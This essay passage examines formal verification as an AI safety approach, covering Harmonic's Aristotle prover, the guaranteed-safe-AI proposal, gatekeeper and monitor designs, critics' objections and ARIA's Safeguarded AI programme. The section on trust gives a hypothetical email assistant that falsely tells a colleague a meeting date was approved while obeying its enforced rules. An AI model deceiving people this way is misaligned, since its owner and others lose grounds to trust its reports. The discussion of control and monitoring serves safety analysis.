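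Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, he adds, it would be hard to give software accurate enough data about the world.

Ammann replies that a model can be useful without being exact. Suppose a model predicts only that a machine will stay below 50 degrees. If the prediction is right, a proof based on it holds whether the real temperature is 20 degrees or 49. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it allows for everything that can happen, along with some things that can't.

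Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to allow for a model that may be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most ε per step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps should be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a plan of 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but about 37% if ε is one in a thousand. Using the formula requires knowing ε, and in a new situation there may be no good way to estimate it.

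The difficulty is clearest in a dispute about machines that make DNA to order. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who later co-wrote the 2024 proposal, had suggested building machines that provably can't make dangerous sequences. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a software-testing library with about a million users, objects that verifying that DNA is safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

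Omohundro replied in a comment on Ammann's essay that he and Tegmark had not meant that. In their proposal, experts on a biosafety board would list safe sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. Ammann suggests a more ambitious approach, which is to predict how each protein in a virus would interact with each protein on the surface of human cells, and treat the virus as dangerous if any pair could let it in. She accepts that this would also rule out some helpful gene therapies and that the full system is beyond current abilities. Omohundro's version is much more believable because the proof only has to show that the machine obeys the list, while the biologists on the board make the hard judgments about which sequences are safe.

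Human values are even harder to state formally. Dalrymple and colleagues take the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about borderline cases. The rule could instead forbid advice that the AI *believes* is harmful, but then someone needs a reliable way to find out what the AI believes. Learning the rule from people's choices doesn't solve the problem, because many sets of values could explain the same choices.

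To account for human behaviour, the proposal recommends modelling everything a person might do and proving that the system stays safe in every case. This suits a lift, which should never close its doors on a hand whatever the passengers do, but not a financial adviser, since some clients will do foolish things whatever advice they get.

Tenev has imagined that Aristotle might one day take current events from the internet, turn them into axioms and draw conclusions. But Lean doesn't check whether an axiom is true. If a newspaper gets a date wrong, Aristotle could produce a valid proof of a false conclusion, and the user would again be relying on an unchecked claim. Achim prefers to limit the approach to problems where people agree on what counts as valid reasoning, but this leaves a similar gap, because two people can accept every step of an argument about assisted dying and still disagree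 about its premises.

People can write good specifications for much of software, chip design and cryptography, which is enough for a valuable business. But that is only a small part of what people would need to specify before they could trust AI in general.

### Trust in an output and trust in an agent

Achim told Cognitive Revolution that people often use interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, as a substitute for trustworthiness. He argued that a Lean proof is the most interpretable output possible. This argument is strong when applied to mathematics, but someone can verify an AI's proof and still have good reason not to trust the AI with other tasks.

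A mathematician can trust a theorem without trusting the AI that proved it. The mathematician reads the formal statement and Lean checks the proof, so the theorem would still be true even if the AI were careless or hostile.

Flight-control code also requires a model of the aircraft, but engineers can avoid trusting the AI. Ammann describes a design for this, the black-box simplex architecture. Suppose a simple backup controller can recover an aircraft from any situation above 1,000 metres. An advanced AI flies the plane while a monitor predicts the next two steps. If those steps would take the plane below 1,000 metres, the backup takes over first. Engineers have to prove that the backup and the monitor work, but they don't have to prove anything about the AI. The guarantee can still fail if ice on the wings makes the plane respond in a way the model doesn't cover.

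Medical advice mixes claims that Lean can check with claims it can't. Suppose that 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 9% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, about 9 of the 10 who are ill and 89 of the 990 who are healthy will test positive, so a patient with a positive result has only about a 9% chance of being ill. Lean can check this calculation, but not whether the 1% applies to this patient, who may have come in because she has symptoms, or whether a 9% chance justifies a painful operation. An adviser can also mislead her with true statements by leaving out a treatment, so she has to trust the AI's choice of what to tell her as well as each statement it makes.

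An assistant that can send email needs even more trust. Its owner could specify that it may write only to people in her address book and may never attach a file from a certain folder, and software could enforce both rules. But if she asked it to arrange a meeting, it could falsely tell a colleague that their manager had approved the date without breaking either rule. She could read every email before it goes out, but then she would lose much of the benefit. Otherwise she has to trust the assistant's honesty and judgment, and a proof that it follows the address-book rule gives her no evidence of either.

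The founders' conclusion therefore holds for the theorem and, as far as the model is accurate, for the aircraft, but mostly fails for the other two. Formal proof lets people use an AI they don't trust when they can specify a good result in advance and check the result before acting on it, but it doesn't make that AI trustworthy for other work.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its three parts

Dalrymple and colleagues set out to extend formal guarantees to AI that acts in the world. The paper's 17 authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Clark Barrett, whose company &Truth now competes with Harmonic. They argue that AI in critical roles should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants, and that testing alone can't show that it does. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed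 within a decade, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

Their design has three parts:

| Part | Purpose | In the aircraft example | What Harmonic supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | describes how the AI's actions affect the world | how the plane responds to its controls and to wind | none for the physical world |
| Specification | defines which effects are acceptable | the plane stays where the backup can recover it | help with drafting, but the customer decides |
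| Verifier | shows that the AI meets the specification, according to the model | a proof that the backup always takes over in time | Aristotle finds the proof, and Lean checks it |

Harmonic mainly supplies the verifier, though the checker it uses is Lean, which is free to everyone. Harmonic's compiler for C and Verilog is the closest thing it has to a world model, since it describes in Lean what a program or circuit does. Pure mathematics needs no world model, which helps explain why Harmonic's approach works best there.

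The 2024 paper also ranks possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. A specification written in ordinary language and interpreted by a black-box AI is at level 2 out of 7, while one that AI assembles entirely from components people have audited is at level 5. When an engineer describes a property in English and Aristotle turns it into a theorem, the resulting specification is close to level 5 if she reads and understands the theorem, but much closer to level 2 if she approves it unread, however rigorous the proof.

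Dalrymple and colleagues recommend training an AI somewhat like Aristotle to do laborious verification. Their version would interact only with a theorem prover and learn only from mathematics and computer science. It would have little knowledge of the outside world and no way to act on it, which would limit any tendency to seek power. Harmonic is less strict, since it sometimes starts from existing language models. When Nathan Labenz of Cognitive Revolution asked Aristotle to prove a conspiracy theory, it replied that the claim was about current events.

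### Critics and replies

Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the paper was drafted and turned down an offer to be a co-author. He likes formal verification but thinks its supporters claim too much for it. In his talk he argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for formal tools to analyze. Ammann largely agrees. The guarantees she has in mind come from a formal model of the world and a check on what the AI proposes to do, so they don't require proving anything about the inside of a large AI.

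Omohundro calls such a check a gatekeeper. The AI can reason in any way, but it must provide a proof for each proposed action, and the gatekeeper allows the action only if the proof is valid. Harmonic takes the same approach to mathematics.

Hatfield-Dodds's more serious objection is that a world model doesn't solve the safety problem: "you've just moved it around a bit." Somebody still has to show that the model matches reality, and he would prefer researchers to spend that time working out directly what could go wrong. Ammann answers that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least lets other people examine and dispute them. That is a real advantage, and the list of assumptions in Harmonic's reports is useful for the same reason, but Ammann is claiming much less than the word "guaranteed" suggests.

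They also disagree about backup systems. Ammann wants a monitor to watch for signs that the world model is wrong. Hatfield-Dodds supports monitoring, but commented on Ammann's essay that monitoring would be pointless if people believed they had a guarantee. Ammann has the better argument, because the guarantee depends on the model being right, and the monitor tests whether it is.

Ammann wants to use this approach on AI that may be able to manipulate people, and another commenter on the essay asked how anyone could model human psychology safely enough to prove that the AI won't. Limiting the AI to questions with one provable answer would help, but the commenter asked how much economically valuable work that would leave. Ammann accepts that the approach is unsuitable for chatbots and is not a complete answer to AI risk. She sees more promise in using it for power grids, supply chains and the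 software that critical services run on.

Hatfield-Dodds also thinks that an AI can't remain just a tool for long, because anyone can turn it into an agent with a simple loop that asks it for the best next action, carries out the answer and asks again. Harmonic's history offers some support for this view, as the company launched Aristotle Agent less than a year after the Olympiad. Omohundro accepts that people can easily convert tools into agents, and sees this as a reason to put gatekeepers on important infrastructure.

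In the same comment on Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds called the whole programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. A supporter replied that this was unfair because the paper was less than a year old and several funded projects were about to test it.

### The research programme in 2025 and 2026

Much of that funding came from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), whose Safeguarded AI programme had £59 million. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes two of the nine teams working on applications. One planned to use many AI controllers, each making local decisions, to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries across Britain's power grid. Grid operators had not adopted this kind of AI because it lacked safety guarantees.

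In November 2025 ARIA abandoned its plan to pay a dedicated team to develop the machine learning the programme needed. ARIA (2025) explained that it expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive soon anyway, judging by the last four or five frontier models. Dalrymple, who had launched the programme, later became its technical adviser, and Ammann took over as director. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme now focuses on a broader set of mathematical tools and their use in cybersecurity. ARIA also named microelectronics as a likely early application.

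ARIA's decision suggests that finding proofs is turning out to be the easier part of the plan. AI companies are developing that ability without public money, and Harmonic is one of several that sell it or give it away. World models and specifications still need a lot of work. ARIA's first applications closely match Harmonic's choice of C and Verilog, probably because world models and specifications are easiest to supply for software and chips.

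The American defence research agency DARPA is trying a different approach with CLARA, a programme it launched in February to build AI components that combine machine learning with automated reasoning (Daigle, 2026, *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*). DARPA says that companies usually attach a reasoning tool to a language model, which provides only weak assurance. The 2025 version of Aristotle was more tightly integrated, since Lean tested each step of its search, but the language model that proposed the steps was still a black box.

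### What Harmonic's leaders say about AI risk

When Achim and Tenev talk about safety, they usually mean reliable software. In 2024 Tenev told Sequoia Capital that, if progress continued, most new software would be provably correct within five to ten years. In January 2026 he extended this prediction to hardware in a statement to Axios.

Near the end of a 90-minute interview, Labenz remarked that the dangers of AI hadn't come up and asked about them. Tenev answered that Harmonic was "not so worried" for the time being because Aristotle's outputs were constrained; it couldn't, for instance, send a request to somebody's Gmail account. He expected the first dangers to look like cybersecurity incidents. By November, Metz was writing that the internet faced its biggest cybersecurity threat in decades and that leading AI systems could find and exploit flaws at great speed.

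Tenev also said that Harmonic would have to take safety much more seriously once it connected the model to the outside world and Aristotle produced more than Lean files. By October 2026 this had partly happened, because Aristotle could edit files in a customer's code repository. Neither founder seems to have said publicly what Harmonic changed as a result.

Tenev added that Harmonic was probably not at "the danger frontier" and could learn from other companies' mistakes. This was fair for a small company with a theorem prover, but it is a poor long-term plan for one whose goal is superintelligence. He seemed aware of this, since he also hoped the others wouldn't "screw up too badly".

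Achim did not answer Labenz's question about danger. His main claim on the subject is that verified output settles the question of trustworthiness, and he said Harmonic would look into how its models do mathematics "down the road". Leaving that for later makes sense for a system that only proves theorems, but less sense for an agent with access to a company's code, because the company also needs to know what the agent might do between proofs.

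Tenev is more concerned about who benefits from AI. He called a future in which giant laboratories make all the discoveries and capture the value "rather dystopian", though he thinks it unlikely. He presents public access to Aristotle as a step towards a better future, in which millions of people use such tools and get the credit for what they find. In the Sequoia and Cognitive Revolution interviews, neither founder discusses an AI that deceives people or escapes their control, apart from the remark about HAL. They don't discuss AI-assisted weapons either.

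Harmonic does not appear to have joined any public commitment on AI safety, and the founders mention none in those interviews. Tenev only repeated the company's principle that humans should be in charge. A more useful commitment would list the outside systems Aristotle is allowed to access and require an independent test before Harmonic adds another. Harmonic already asks its customers to write this kind of specification for their own software.
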